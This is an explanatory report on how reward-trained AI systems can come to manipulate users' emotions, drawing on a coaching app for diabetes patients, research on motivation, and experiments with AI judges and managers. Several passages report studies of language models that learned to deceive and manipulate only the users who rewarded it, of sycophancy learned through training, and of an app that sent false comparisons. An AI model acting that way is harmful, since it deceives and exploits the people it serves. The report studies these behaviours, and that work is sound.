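# When AI systems optimize human behavior by manipulating emotions and feedback

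## How a system's reward comes to depend on a person's feelings

Companies and researchers build many AI systems to get people to do things such as walk more, finish a shift, keep scrolling, press a thumbs-up or come back tomorrow. Such a system tries out messages, posts or replies, and an algorithm shifts it toward whichever ones produce more of the behavior. Feelings affect the results because people act on them. Someone who feels proud may go for another walk, and someone who feels guilty about logging off may stay. So a system rewarded for getting people to walk or stay online can end up provoking pride or guilt, even if nobody asked for that and the system has no model of emotion.

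### A coaching app, step by step

*Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes* (Yom-Tov, Feraru and colleagues, 2017) describes a small trial that shows the whole loop. The researchers gave 27 sedentary patients an exercise plan and a phone app, and the phone's motion sensor detected any walk of ten minutes or longer. Every morning, an algorithm received a short description of each of the 20 patients in the treatment group: minutes walked the day before and so far that week, progress toward the weekly goal, age, gender, and the number of days since each kind of message was last sent.

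Based on that description, the algorithm chose among four options. It could criticize the patient ("You need to exercise to reach your activity goals"), praise the patient for keeping to the plan, praise the patient for beating others ("You are exercising more than the average person in your group"), or send nothing. The rule a system uses to make such a choice is called its policy. For the first three months, the researchers used a policy they had written by hand, which included a lot of randomness. After that, the system used a learned policy.

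Nobody measured how the message affected the patient's feelings. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) treats affect, the psychological term for feelings and moods, as part of how people reason and find the motivation to act. If this is right, a text that changes how a patient feels about today's walk can change whether the walk happens. That remains an inference in the diabetes trial, because the phone recorded walking but not shame or pride. The algorithm could work without data on those feelings as long as walking varied with the message.

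The next morning the app divided the minutes walked since the message by the minutes walked the day before. This ratio was the reward, the number the algorithm was trained to maximize. Each day the algorithm refitted a statistical model to all the past cases and predicted the ratio that each of the four options would bring. It chose options with higher predictions more often, but the researchers tuned the lottery so that even an unpromising message had more than a one-in-ten chance of being sent, which let the algorithm keep learning about it. If comparing patients with other people gets them to walk more, the algorithm will therefore send more comparisons.

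The ratio is an odd thing to maximize because it can reward uneven walking over steady walking. A patient who walks 30 minutes every day earns a 1 each time. A patient who alternates between 10 minutes and 50 walks just as much in total, but the ratios alternate between 5 and 0.2, an average of 2.6. The doctors cared about health, which is harder to measure, so the ratio served as a proxy. Nearly every system of this kind has one. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the reward in adaptive health coaching is often a short-term behavioral proxy. Raising it does not necessarily improve lasting health.

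The system's horizon, the length of time over which an action's effects count toward its reward, was one day. Over time, patients can get used to a daily text or come to find it a burden, and criticism in particular may reduce their willingness to exercise for its own sake, a loss that economists call crowding out. None of these effects lowers the algorithm's reward on the day it picks the message. A later randomized trial, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, still used this design. It sent daily texts chosen by a learning algorithm to people with both diabetes and symptoms of depression, whose feelings presumably have a significant effect on how they respond to the messages.

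Chatbot developers collect people's ratings of replies, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward is therefore a prediction of approval, and approval depends on how a reply makes the rater feel as well as on whether it is right. For feeds and companion apps, the reward tends to be based on engagement, meaning time spent, messages sent and return visits.

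Papers in this literature use "feedback" for messages going in opposite directions. Yom-Tov and colleagues use it for the daily text that the system sends to people, while Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, use it for a thumbs-up that people give the system. To avoid confusion, this report uses "feedback" for what the system tells people about how they are doing, and "user reaction" for whatever people give back, from a heart to a return visit.

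### What counts as manipulation

The researchers never divided the patients in the treatment group into smaller groups, so the message comparing a patient with the average person in their group referred to a group that didn't exist. They let the algorithm send it regardless of the facts, because ruling out messages would have limited what the algorithm could learn.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four criteria in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper does not settle on a single definition, and applying the criteria to the app shows why.

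A system has an incentive to do something if doing it raises the reward in training. Researchers define this precisely with causal diagrams. The app has an incentive to send made-up comparisons if they get people walking. The incentive alone doesn't mean the app will send them, because a system with little data or a weak learning method may never discover what raises the reward.

Intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects its objective, and they say that this implies nothing about minds. By this criterion, a comparison sent through the app's lottery to test its effect looks like an accident, while one sent because the model predicts more walking is part of a pattern. But it is doubtful that a regression plans anything, and researchers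 have no agreed test for intent even in far more capable systems.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The patients knew that the app was meant to get them to walk, but they had no obvious way of knowing that the group was fictional. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much a person must be unaware of for an influence to count as covert: how the system decides, how its makers trained it, or that it exists at all.

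On one account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. This is hard to apply because it requires estimating how people would have developed otherwise, and they often change for their own reasons. It also doesn't count manipulation as harmful when the results are good. Making organ donation the default on a form raises registrations by exploiting inertia, and many people are glad of the result. A diabetic who walks further because of a small lie is probably healthier.

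For systems driven by reward, a workable definition of manipulation is influence that the system has an incentive to exert, that works covertly or by exploiting a weakness, and that the person would not endorse if they understood it. This definition replaces a test for harm with the person's own judgment. It also leaves out intent, which nobody can yet measure, so it sometimes counts accidental influence as manipulation. The philosopher Joel Rudinow likewise included both covert and other means in 1978, when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, a definition discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also use endorsement to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation, though they add that researchers disagree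 about where the line falls in practice.

Take one patient and one evening walk. If the app shows her that her blood sugar was lower on the days she walked, and leaves the conclusion to her, it persuades her honestly. If her insurer threatens to drop her unless she meets a target, that is coercion: it leaves her a single acceptable option, and she gives in precisely because her reasoning works. "Well done" after a good week is ordinary encouragement. It acts on her feelings and tells her next to nothing, but the feeling fits the facts. (Appeals to emotion are not suspect as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic warnings about smoking, which may contain no new information and still do not seem clearly manipulative.)

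Praise for outwalking an imaginary group is different, because the patient is proud of beating people who don't exist and the app gives her no way to find out. It is harder to say whether she would endorse it. Some patients would laugh it off because they signed up for a push, and others would feel cheated. Under the definition, the answer therefore depends on the patient, which is inconvenient for regulators but seems right.

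Covertness is the most disputed of the criteria. Carroll and colleagues think it is likely a requirement, because they class an influence that people notice as persuasion if people assent to it and as coercion if they don't. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, offers a guilt trip as a counterexample. A father who thinks New York is dangerous repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she cancels her holiday. Nothing about this is hidden, and she could have gone. Klenk's argument seems stronger, and it matters for AI because a chatbot that pleads with a user not to leave does so openly. This is why the definition includes a clause about exploiting a weakness.

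Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the influencer does not care whether the method shows the other person any reason to act. An algorithm that picks texts based on the next day's minutes fits this description almost perfectly. But the description may be too broad, because an algorithm that came to send honest reminders purely because they worked would arguably fit it too.

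The dispute over harm has practical consequences. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is getting around a person's reasoning, which every manipulation does. Outcome harm depends on what the person then believes or does. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. The imaginary walking group would be a process harm, but the Act very probably wouldn't cover it.

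### Three ways a system comes to manipulate

Suppose an app reliably makes its users feel guilty. Its designers may have written messages that do this, the model may have copied the behavior from human text, or training may have rewarded it. Users may notice no difference, but each cause needs a different remedy. Developers would delete the message in the first case, change the training data in the second, and change the reward in the third.

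The old way is for people to write the manipulation into a system, as in subscriptions that are quick to start and hard to cancel. The coaching app is partly an example, since people wrote the sentence about the group and the algorithm learned only when to send it and to whom. Only models trained on human writing pick up manipulation by copying it. Novels and internet text contain plenty of manipulation, often too subtle to filter out, and a model that learns to continue such text learns the techniques.

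The clearest demonstration that reward can lead a model to manipulate people comes from Williams and Carroll, who trained language models on simulated users' reactions. Some of these users were gameable, meaning that harmful tactics could get them to react positively, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of users were gameable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

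To tell these origins apart in a system whose history nobody knows, investigators can test for design by reading the message templates and instructions, removing the suspicious ones, and seeing what manipulation remains. Akbulut and colleagues ran something close to this test on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They told the model to win people over to one side of a policy question without revealing that goal. When they also told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only the hidden goal and instructed it not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%.

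Most of the manipulation therefore came from the instruction. The remaining 8.8% is harder to explain. It could come from habits the model copied or was rewarded for, and some of it may reflect having a side to argue for. The control group read static cards instead of talking to a model, so the experiment did not measure the rate for a model without an agenda.

To tell whether a model learned a behavior by copying text or through reward, researchers compare versions of the model saved at different stages of training. A behavior already present in the base model, which has only learned to predict text, cannot have come from people's ratings. Most of this work concerns sycophancy, which is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) examines how a user's stated opinion affects 13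 base and later-stage models, and the earlier findings it reviews conflict. One group reported sycophancy in pretrained models in 2023, but an attempt to reproduce this on OpenAI's base models failed. An analysis of Anthropic's rating data found that agreeing with the user was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, so training on those ratings could have produced sycophancy.

Another approach is to examine the data used at each stage of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores both the example conversations that a model learns to imitate and the preference data by how far they lie along a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy. If the example conversations already tend toward sycophancy, imitation could account for at least some of the behavior before the model is trained on any ratings.

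The most direct way to test whether reward drives a habit is to change the reward and hold everything else fixed. A habit copied from text should mostly survive the change, while one that training rewards should grow as training continues, fade when the reward is removed, and appear where the reward is highest. Williams and Carroll found that models directed their worst behavior at the 2% of users who rewarded it. This is strong evidence that reward played a role, because imitation alone would not explain the targeting. Their users were simulated, though, so the result shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often training on real users has produced it.

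Reward training can only strengthen behavior that a model already produces at least occasionally. Models can learn guilt trips from human text, so when a model guilt-trips a user, the behavior will often have been both copied and rewarded.

Outsiders can rarely run any of these tests on commercial systems. Carroll and colleagues discuss the angry posts and clickbait that spread on social media. A ranking algorithm may have learned that angry posts keep people on the site and promoted them for that reason, or people may write and share so many of them that they would spread under almost any ranking. Determining which explanation is right requires the company's models and data, which the company has little reason to share if they might show that its product manipulates people.

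## When controlling feedback raises effort and when it lowers it

The coaching app chose each morning between criticism, praise and silence. Psychologists and economists have studied similar choices since the early 1970s, mostly those made by teachers, bosses or experimenters. People usually do more work while they are being pressured or paid. They can become less willing to do it once the pressure or payment stops, and in some experiments they do less even while it continues. Much of the research is about predicting which of these will happen.

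### The same words as pressure and as information

In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci gave college students a three-dimensional puzzle called Soma. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes the three sessions he ran. In the first, everyone played freely. In the second, Deci paid one group a dollar for each puzzle they solved and paid the other group nothing. In the third, everyone played freely again, without pay, and the students who had earned money spent less time on the puzzles than those who never had.

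The time people spend on a task when nobody asks them to has since become the standard measure of intrinsic motivation, the willingness to do something for its own sake. The result was evidence against what Gagné and Deci (2005), in *Self determination theory & work motivation*, call additivity, the hypothesis that interest in a task and pay for doing it simply add up. Deci's paper also reported that praise had the opposite effect from money and left students more interested.

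Deci and Richard Ryan developed cognitive evaluation theory to explain both results. They assumed that people need to feel that their actions are their own (autonomy) and that they are good at what they do (competence). A payment, a deadline or a remark changes a person's interest in a task by affecting these needs. If she takes it as an attempt to control her, she feels less autonomous, starts to see her behavior as caused by something outside herself, and loses interest. She gains interest if she takes it as a sign that she is doing well. Most payments and remarks are partly controlling and partly informative, so the effect depends on which aspect the person feels more strongly.

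Deci and Ryan (1987) distinguish intentional behavior that a person herself regulates from intentional behavior that some force controls, and that force can be inside her. A student who revises because she would otherwise despise herself has decided to revise, but she is still under pressure.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) lays out the theory's predictions about money. Paying people simply for working on a task should reduce their interest, because it controls them and gives them no information about their ability. Paying them for doing well controls them even more, since they have to meet a standard, but it can also show them that they are good at the task, which offsets some of the harm. A surprise payment afterwards should have no effect, because nobody was working for it.

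The overjustification effect is a rival explanation that doesn't rely on needs for autonomy or competence. On this view, people infer why they did something after the fact, and if they were paid, they conclude that they did it for the money and can't have liked it much. This explanation makes nearly the same predictions about payment as cognitive evaluation theory. But only cognitive evaluation theory, with its focus on feeling controlled, gives a reason to expect two equally flattering comments to have different effects when no money is involved.

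In *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere* (1982), Ryan had 128 undergraduates search for figures hidden in drawings. Half got informational feedback, which gave their scores and indicated that they had done considerably better than average. The other half got controlling feedback, such as "Excellent, you should keep up the good work". Ryan then left each student alone with more puzzles and some magazines and watched whether they went back to the puzzles. Students who got controlling feedback had less intrinsic motivation than the others, even when they gave the feedback to themselves.

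In an earlier experiment that Deci and colleagues also describe, the pressure was more personal. The experimenter told some students that most of his data so far had been useless, but that they were doing really well and he could use theirs if they kept it up. He told others only that they were doing really well compared with most people. Again, the students who heard the first message, which hinted that the experimenter needed them, lost more interest.

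The coaching app's reminder that a patient needed to exercise to reach her goals reads like Ryan's controlling feedback, and its line about beating the average of her imaginary group reads like his informational feedback. Cognitive evaluation theory concerns how a message feels to the recipient, so a false comparison should work as well as a true one until the patient learns it is false.

The evidence on wording is well known but limited. Deci and colleagues found only four experiments that compared controlling with informational praise. Research on choice gives the autonomy half of the theory broader support. *The effects of choice on intrinsic motivation and related outcomes* (2008) pooled 41 studies and found that letting people choose raised their intrinsic motivation, effort and performance. The effect on motivation was larger when the comparison group worked under the most controlling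 conditions. Choices that were irrelevant to what people were learning helped more than relevant ones. This is easier to explain if people like having a say than if they value choice only because it gets them a better task.

### What the pooled experiments show

Deci and colleagues pooled 128 laboratory experiments from published articles and unpublished dissertations. Each had an unpaid comparison group and a task that people found at least mildly interesting. The table gives results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A negative number means people who got the payment or praise showed less intrinsic motivation afterwards.

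| What people got | Free time spent on the task | Interest they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| A surprise payment or prize | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
| A payment that did not depend on the task | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.21 (not significant) |
| A payment for working on the task | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A payment for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A payment for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.01 (not significant) |

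A d of −0.40 is a moderate effect. If results follow a bell curve, it means that the average paid participant later spent less free time on the task than about 66% of the unpaid ones. The effects of the different payments rank roughly as the theory predicts, but the differences between them are small and partly within the margin of error.

The effects on stated interest are much weaker. In 17 studies that reported the correlation between free time and stated interest, it averaged only 0.35. People may be bad at noticing that their interest has dropped, or free time may partly measure something else, such as a feeling that the paid part of the day is over.

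Praise helped college students (0.43 on free time) but made no clear difference to children (0.11). Payment did by far the most damage when it depended on performance and participants got less than the full amount (−0.88 on free time). Deci and colleagues point out that many workplaces pay this way. But people who get a partial payment also learn that they did badly, and that news may cause most of the damage. In three studies where everyone heard that they had performed poorly, adding a payment made no further difference.

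Judy Cameron and David Pierce, however, had pooled a smaller set of studies in 1994, found little harm, and urged psychologists to abandon cognitive evaluation theory. Deci and colleagues objected that Cameron and Pierce had mixed boring tasks with interesting ones, used some unsuitable comparison groups, and misclassified several experiments. The objection about boring tasks seems right to me in substance.

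 A theory about losing interest has nothing to predict for people who had no interest to lose.

In 2001 Cameron, Banko and Pierce separated boring tasks from interesting ones and came closer to their opponents' view. They found that payment raised intrinsic motivation on boring tasks and praise raised it on interesting ones. On interesting tasks, payments lowered it if people expected them and the payments depended little on how well people performed. The two sides still disagree about pay for doing well. Deci and colleagues found that it reduced the free time people spent on a task, while Cameron, Banko and Pierce found that it increased intrinsic motivation or made no difference. Partial payments, with their effect of −0.88, may be one reason, because an average depends on how many of the pooled experiments paid people less than the full amount.

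Most of these experiments measure what people do after the payment or praise has ended. In 1996, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi instead examined whether feedback improves performance. They pooled 607 effects and found that it did on average (d = 0.41), but more than a third of the effects were negative. Whether the feedback was praise or criticism did not explain the difference. They proposed that feedback helps when it directs attention to the task, but is less effective or even lowers performance when it directs attention to the self. If they are right, praise like "you're a natural" may lower performance because it directs attention to the self.

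*The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found that criticism lowered intrinsic motivation and people's sense of competence compared with praise. The effect was much smaller when criticism was compared with neutral feedback or none, so a good part of the gap comes from praise raising motivation. The smaller effect is the relevant one for a coach deciding between sending a critical message and saying nothing.

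### Small payments and minimum requirements

Economists took up the subject late, and their experiments mostly measure effort while the incentive is in place. Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a test similar to a university entrance exam. Everyone was paid 60 shekels (about $17) for coming. One group got nothing more, and the other three also got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels per correct answer.

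The unpaid students averaged about 28 correct answers. Those paid a tenth of a shekel, roughly three cents, averaged 23, while the groups paid 1 and 3 shekels both averaged a little over 34. The larger payments therefore got better results than the smallest one, which got worse results than no payment.

The same happened outside the laboratory. Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli high-school pupils who go door to door in pairs to collect for charity. They promised some pairs 1% of what they collected, others 10%, and the rest nothing. The unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average, the pairs on 1% about 154, and the pairs on 10% about 219. Here even the larger payment didn't quite make up for the drop in collections caused by offering money.

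Decision Science News quotes a reanalysis of the test scores that compares the effect with the variation among students. The middle-ranked student in the 0.1-shekel group got 24 answers right and the middle-ranked student in the 1-shekel group got 37, a gap of 13. But within the 1-shekel group, the students a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking were also 13 answers apart, and the best and worst were 34 apart. With 40 students in each group, a few unusually able or lazy ones could shift an average noticeably, though this doesn't refute the finding.

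Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied pressure without payment. In their game, an agent holds 120 points and decides how many to give up, and a principal receives two points for each one. Before the agent decides, the principal can either impose a minimum or leave the choice open. A purely selfish agent would give exactly the minimum if there is one and nothing otherwise, so the principal would gain by imposing a minimum on such an agent.

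Most agents gave less under a minimum. When the principal could demand 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if left free and about 12 if controlled. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, they were nearly equal because the rule forced selfish agents to give a substantial amount. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

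*Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) repeated the two weaker versions of the game four times with 476 people and largely confirmed that some agents give less when the principal controls them. But the loss was usually too small to cancel what the principal gained from the minimum. The same people's answers to a questionnaire about imaginary jobs, however, matched the strong results of the original study.

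To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people and paid them all the same fee whatever they decided. This time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem more willing to punish a distrustful boss when it costs them nothing, so surveys that ask workers how they would react to monitoring may exaggerate the reaction. In a later version of the game, players first came to an informal agreement, and the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides.

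Asri and Asri (2026), in *Rethinking worker motivation*, report an online experiment that is closer to app-based work. They hired 2,400 people in the United States and India to transcribe handwritten Latin texts in three-minute rounds, paid them per correct word, and let them quit at any time. One group got only this pay. In a second group, the best of every five workers also won a bonus. The other two groups got encouraging or critical messages as they worked.

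The bonus reduced total output. Top performers worked harder, but many others quit early after failing to win, and their lost work outweighed the gain. The critical messages ("Try harder!" and "Is this the best you can do?") reduced performance and made workers more likely to report feeling disrespected. The encouraging messages had no measurable effect.

Neither critical message tells a worker anything about her transcription, and one of them is rude, so this is not a test of criticism in general. Asri and Asri discuss the result together with research on incivility. The failure of praise is more surprising next to the 0.33 that Deci and colleagues found, but their figure is for unpaid free time after an interesting task, whereas these workers were paid to copy out Latin, which most people don't find interesting. Asri and Asri also describe the effects as universal because they found no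 difference between men and women or between the two countries, but two countries and one website are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

### Two ways to model the effect

The Swiss economist Bruno Frey put the two opposing forces into one formula. A worker chooses her effort E so that the benefit she gets from it, B, exceeds the cost, C, by as much as possible. Both depend on her effort and on the pressure P that her boss applies. Her best choice is the point at which a little more effort would add exactly as much cost as benefit. In symbols, B_E = C_E, where the subscript means "the change that a little more effort brings". If the pressure goes up slightly, both sides of this equation shift, and her effort has to move until they are equal again. Working out how far it moves gives

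dE/dP = (B_EP − C_EP) / (C_EE − B_EE)

The left side is the change in effort for a small increase in pressure. C_EP is how pressure changes the cost of working a little harder. If the boss docks pay for slacking, the cost of working harder falls relative to not working, so C_EP is negative and −C_EP raises effort. Frey calls this the disciplining effect. B_EP is how pressure changes the benefit of working a little harder, including the enjoyment. In standard economics it is zero. If pressure spoils the enjoyment, B_EP is negative and lowers effort, which is the crowding effect. B_EP can also be positive when people experience the intervention as support.

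The denominator measures how quickly effort becomes harder and less beneficial as a person does more of it. It is always positive at the person's best choice, so it affects how much effort changes but not whether it rises or falls. Someone already near exhaustion will barely respond either way. Effort rises if the disciplining effect is larger than the crowding effect and falls if it is smaller.

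Suppose, for example, that a worker does 10 units of work because she enjoys it. Each unit of pressure takes away 2 of these and adds 1 that she does to avoid trouble. With 5 units of pressure, she does 5 units of work, none of it for enjoyment, so any further pressure only adds work. She is back to 10 units of work with 10 units of pressure, and does 15 with 15. Her boss will conclude that pressure fails if he tries 5 units, but that it succeeds if he starts with 15. If that pressure then stops and her enjoyment does not return, she does no work.

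This resembles the results from Haifa but doesn't quite fit them. In Frey's formula a tiny push produces a tiny change, whereas an offer of three cents per answer lowered the students' scores by about five answers. It seems more likely that the offer of money, however small, changed how they saw the situation. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) describe the explanation that Gneezy and Rustichini favored, in which students who hear nothing about payment per answer assume that the fee for showing up covers the work, and they work hard in return. Students who are offered a tenth of a shekel per answer learn that answers have a price and that it is very low.

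Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003) presents a general model in which incentives carry information. The manager knows something the worker doesn't, such as how unpleasant the task is or how able the worker is. A manager with a pleasant task has less need to offer a bonus, so a worker who is offered one will suspect that the task is unpleasant.

Imagine that success is worth 6 to her and that the work will cost her 2 if it is pleasant and 8 if it isn't. She thinks both are equally likely, expects a cost of 5, and gets started. Now suppose the manager offers a bonus of 1, and she believes that managers do this only for unpleasant tasks. She expects a cost of 8 for a gain of 7 and says no. A bonus of 3 would win her back, since 9 is more than 8. But by then she has learned that the task is unpleasant, and she won't do it for nothing next time. (In the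 full model she also has some impression of the task herself, so a manager can't hide an unpleasant one just by keeping quiet.)

A shrewd manager would anticipate this and never offer the bonus of 1. Bénabou and Tirole therefore conclude that incentives motivate people weakly in the short run and harm motivation only in the long run. Real managers may be less shrewd. Gneezy and Rustichini told another 53 students that they would earn 1 shekel for each correct answer a test-taker gave, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker a tenth of it. The vast majority wrongly expected the payment to help.

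The model applies equally to ability. A worker whose manager checks on her every hour may conclude that the manager thinks little of her, which is close to what the agents in Kosfeld and Falk's game reported. Unlike Frey's formula, the model also predicts that a bonus should do no harm of this kind if the worker knows that it came from a lottery, or that whoever set it knows nothing about her or the task, because she can infer nothing from it.

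### What predicts the direction

Initial interest matters most for payments, because payment can only crowd out interest that people already have. Deci and colleagues found 13 experiments that offered payment for both an interesting and a dull task. In some of the early ones, payment lowered motivation for the interesting task and raised it for the dull one. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (2023) uses the same idea to reconcile two popular rules, "pay enough or don't pay at all" and "pay, but not too much". It predicts that money is more likely to crowd out motivation in people who start with a lot of it. Sedentary patients who dislike exercise may therefore lose little motivation from a controlling app, at least until they start to enjoy their walks.

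According to *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, criticism does less damage when the task is interesting. Interest seems to protect people from discouraging news, though it also exposes them to the side effects of payment. The meta-analysis also found that criticism is less demotivating when it includes advice on how to improve, and when it compares people with a fixed standard instead of with each other. "You walked 15 minutes of your planned 30, so try a second walk after dinner" should therefore do less harm than "most people walked more than you".

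The size of a payment affects what people do while they can earn it, but it is less clear that a large payment preserves their interest in the work. The economist David Huffman and a co-author studied paid workers in a real job and found that strong performance pay also crowded out interest. Such pay tends to raise output, which can hide the loss. A minority of the workers reported that the pay had made them more motivated, so the overall effect may depend on who is in the workforce.

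It also matters whether the employer measures quality or quantity. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled 183 sets of results covering 212,468 people in schools, jobs and sports. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, whether or not there were incentives. It predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. They argue that assembling a lot of boxes takes little more than persistence, while complex work takes a personal investment that outside pressure doesn't supply.

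These are mostly correlations, and Cerasoli and colleagues accept that good performance may also make people enjoy their work. Still, incentives look best when performance is measured by quantity, so an employer who counts only minutes, words or deliveries can miss a decline in quality. Intrinsic motivation also mattered less to performance when incentives were tied directly to performance, as with a sales commission, than when the link was looser, as with a salary.

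Finally, the effect on effort depends on whether the pressure stays in place. In a 1992 meta-analysis by Wiersma, which Deci and colleagues discuss, incentives raised performance while people could still earn them (d = 0.34) but lowered the free time people spent on the task afterwards (d = −0.50). Other reviews disagree about the gain in performance, but if Wiersma is right, a manager who never removes the incentive may never see the drop in time people freely spend on the task.

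The loss of motivation can persist after the payments stop. In experiments with children, the effect of expected payments on how much free time they spent on the activity was −0.40 immediately afterwards, −0.49 within a week and −0.53 after more than a week. There were too few delayed tests on adults to tell whether the same holds for them. Deci and colleagues found only two experiments that paid people over several sessions and had an unpaid comparison group. Together they had nine paid participants.

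## How people work when an AI judges or manages them

In nearly all the crowding-out experiments, the pressure came from a person, such as an experimenter who praised the students or another player who imposed a minimum. Employers now give some of this work to software, a practice called algorithmic management. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (2026) describes how it has spread from gig platforms to logistics, retail and healthcare.

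Whether the older findings apply to machines depends on why people dislike control. If they dislike losing autonomy, a machine's demands should discourage them about as much as a boss's. If they dislike being distrusted, a machine's demands should discourage them less, because software has no opinion of them. But people may also work hard to please whoever is judging them, in which case they would work less hard for a machine.

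Researchers have mostly studied how people work under an AI judge or manager by using machines whose behavior was fixed in advance. None of the machines in the main experiments learned from workers' reactions, so the results show how people respond to a machine, but not what a machine would learn to do to them.

### A minimum imposed by an algorithm

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, came closest to repeating Kosfeld and Falk's game with a machine. They paired 244 workers, nearly all students, with 244 principals. The workers had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to the exact middle of a bar. Each correct slider earned 12 points for the worker and 12 for the principal. In some rounds, workers had to complete a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, or they earned nothing. In some pairs, the principal decided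 each round whether to impose the minimum. In the others, an algorithm decided at random on the principal's behalf, though the workers knew only that an algorithm was deciding.

Over five rounds, workers placed more sliders when a human imposed a minimum than when a human set none. An algorithm's minimum made no difference. Workers under a minimum did equally well whether a human or an algorithm had imposed it, but those without one did less for a human than for an algorithm, which is why only the human's minimum made a difference.

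The evidence for this is weak. Both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058 and 0.055), and neither appeared in the first round alone, which the researchers had planned to analyze first. The human principals also chose when to impose the minimum, so their workers were not randomly assigned to face one.

Workers reported less motivation when a human controlled them, even though they worked harder in that condition. On a five-point scale, they rated their motivation at 4.01 when a human left them free and 3.39 when a human controlled them. With the algorithm, the figures were 3.83 and 3.81. The ratings support the idea that people resent distrust more than they resent rules, but their mismatch with output is another reason to be careful with surveys about how workers would react to monitoring.

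The workers then played a game in which they could entrust points to the same principal. Those who had faced a minimum were less likely to send any points, and the researchers found no difference between minimums imposed by humans and by the algorithm. A manager who leaves unpopular decisions to software may therefore still be blamed for them.

Two earlier experiments that Dorner and Fellner-Röhling review suggest people do respond to a human's intentions. In the 2018 experiment, workers put in more effort when their principal waived control than when a neutral third party did. In the 2025 experiment, participants chose higher effort when a human manager set the threshold for a bonus than when an automated process did. The 2018 result is hard to reconcile with the slider experiment, where the people a human had left free worked the least.

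### Writing for an AI judge

People may worry about a judge's taste when they write, but not when they place a slider, because the placement is either right or wrong. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 American volunteers to write a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. Some volunteers learned that a group of people would rate their message, and others that an AI would. Some in each group could also earn a cent for every point of their rating, up to a dollar, plus $10 if their message was among the top 20. The researchers timed the volunteers' writing without telling them.

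Unpaid volunteers spent an average of 294 seconds writing for human judges and about 7 seconds less writing for the AI, a difference that could easily be chance. With pay, the gap was 23 seconds, a borderline result. The effect was clearer among volunteers who cared less about the cause, measured by how much priority they thought the government should give to food shortages. In this group, the AI judge reduced writing time by 36 seconds without pay and 40 seconds with it, or 12 to 14%. The more committed volunteers showed no clear effect.

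Pay added 42 seconds for people writing for human judges and 26 seconds for people writing for the AI, so there was no sign of crowding out. But it did not close the gap between the two groups.

The less committed volunteers reacted more, which is surprising because research on crowding out suggests that highly motivated people have the most to lose. But caring about hungry people is different from enjoying writing, and it may give a volunteer a reason to write well no matter who grades the result.

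Abel and colleagues also asked volunteers to rate their judges. Unpaid volunteers rated the AI about 1.1 points out of 10 lower than the human judges on its ability to find the most effective messages, 0.7 lower on fairness and 0.5 lower on transparency. People have little reason to work carefully if they think the judge can't tell good writing from bad. When the researchers adjusted for this doubt, the drop in writing time among less committed volunteers shrank by about a quarter. Adjusting for fairness or transparency made less difference.

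That leaves most of the drop unexplained. Doubt about the judge should matter more to people whose pay depends on the rating, yet the drop was nearly as large without pay. The researchers truthfully told another group that the AI would assess how sympathetic, moving and relatable their message was. These volunteers came to expect emotional language to score well, but they didn't rate the AI higher as a judge or work harder.

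Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found in *When an AI Judges Your Work* that people wrote more text for an AI judge than for a human one. They hired 208 American online workers to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life, and told each worker that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were. A caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar. Because the number of bonuses was fixed, expecting a more lenient judge gave workers no reason to slack off.

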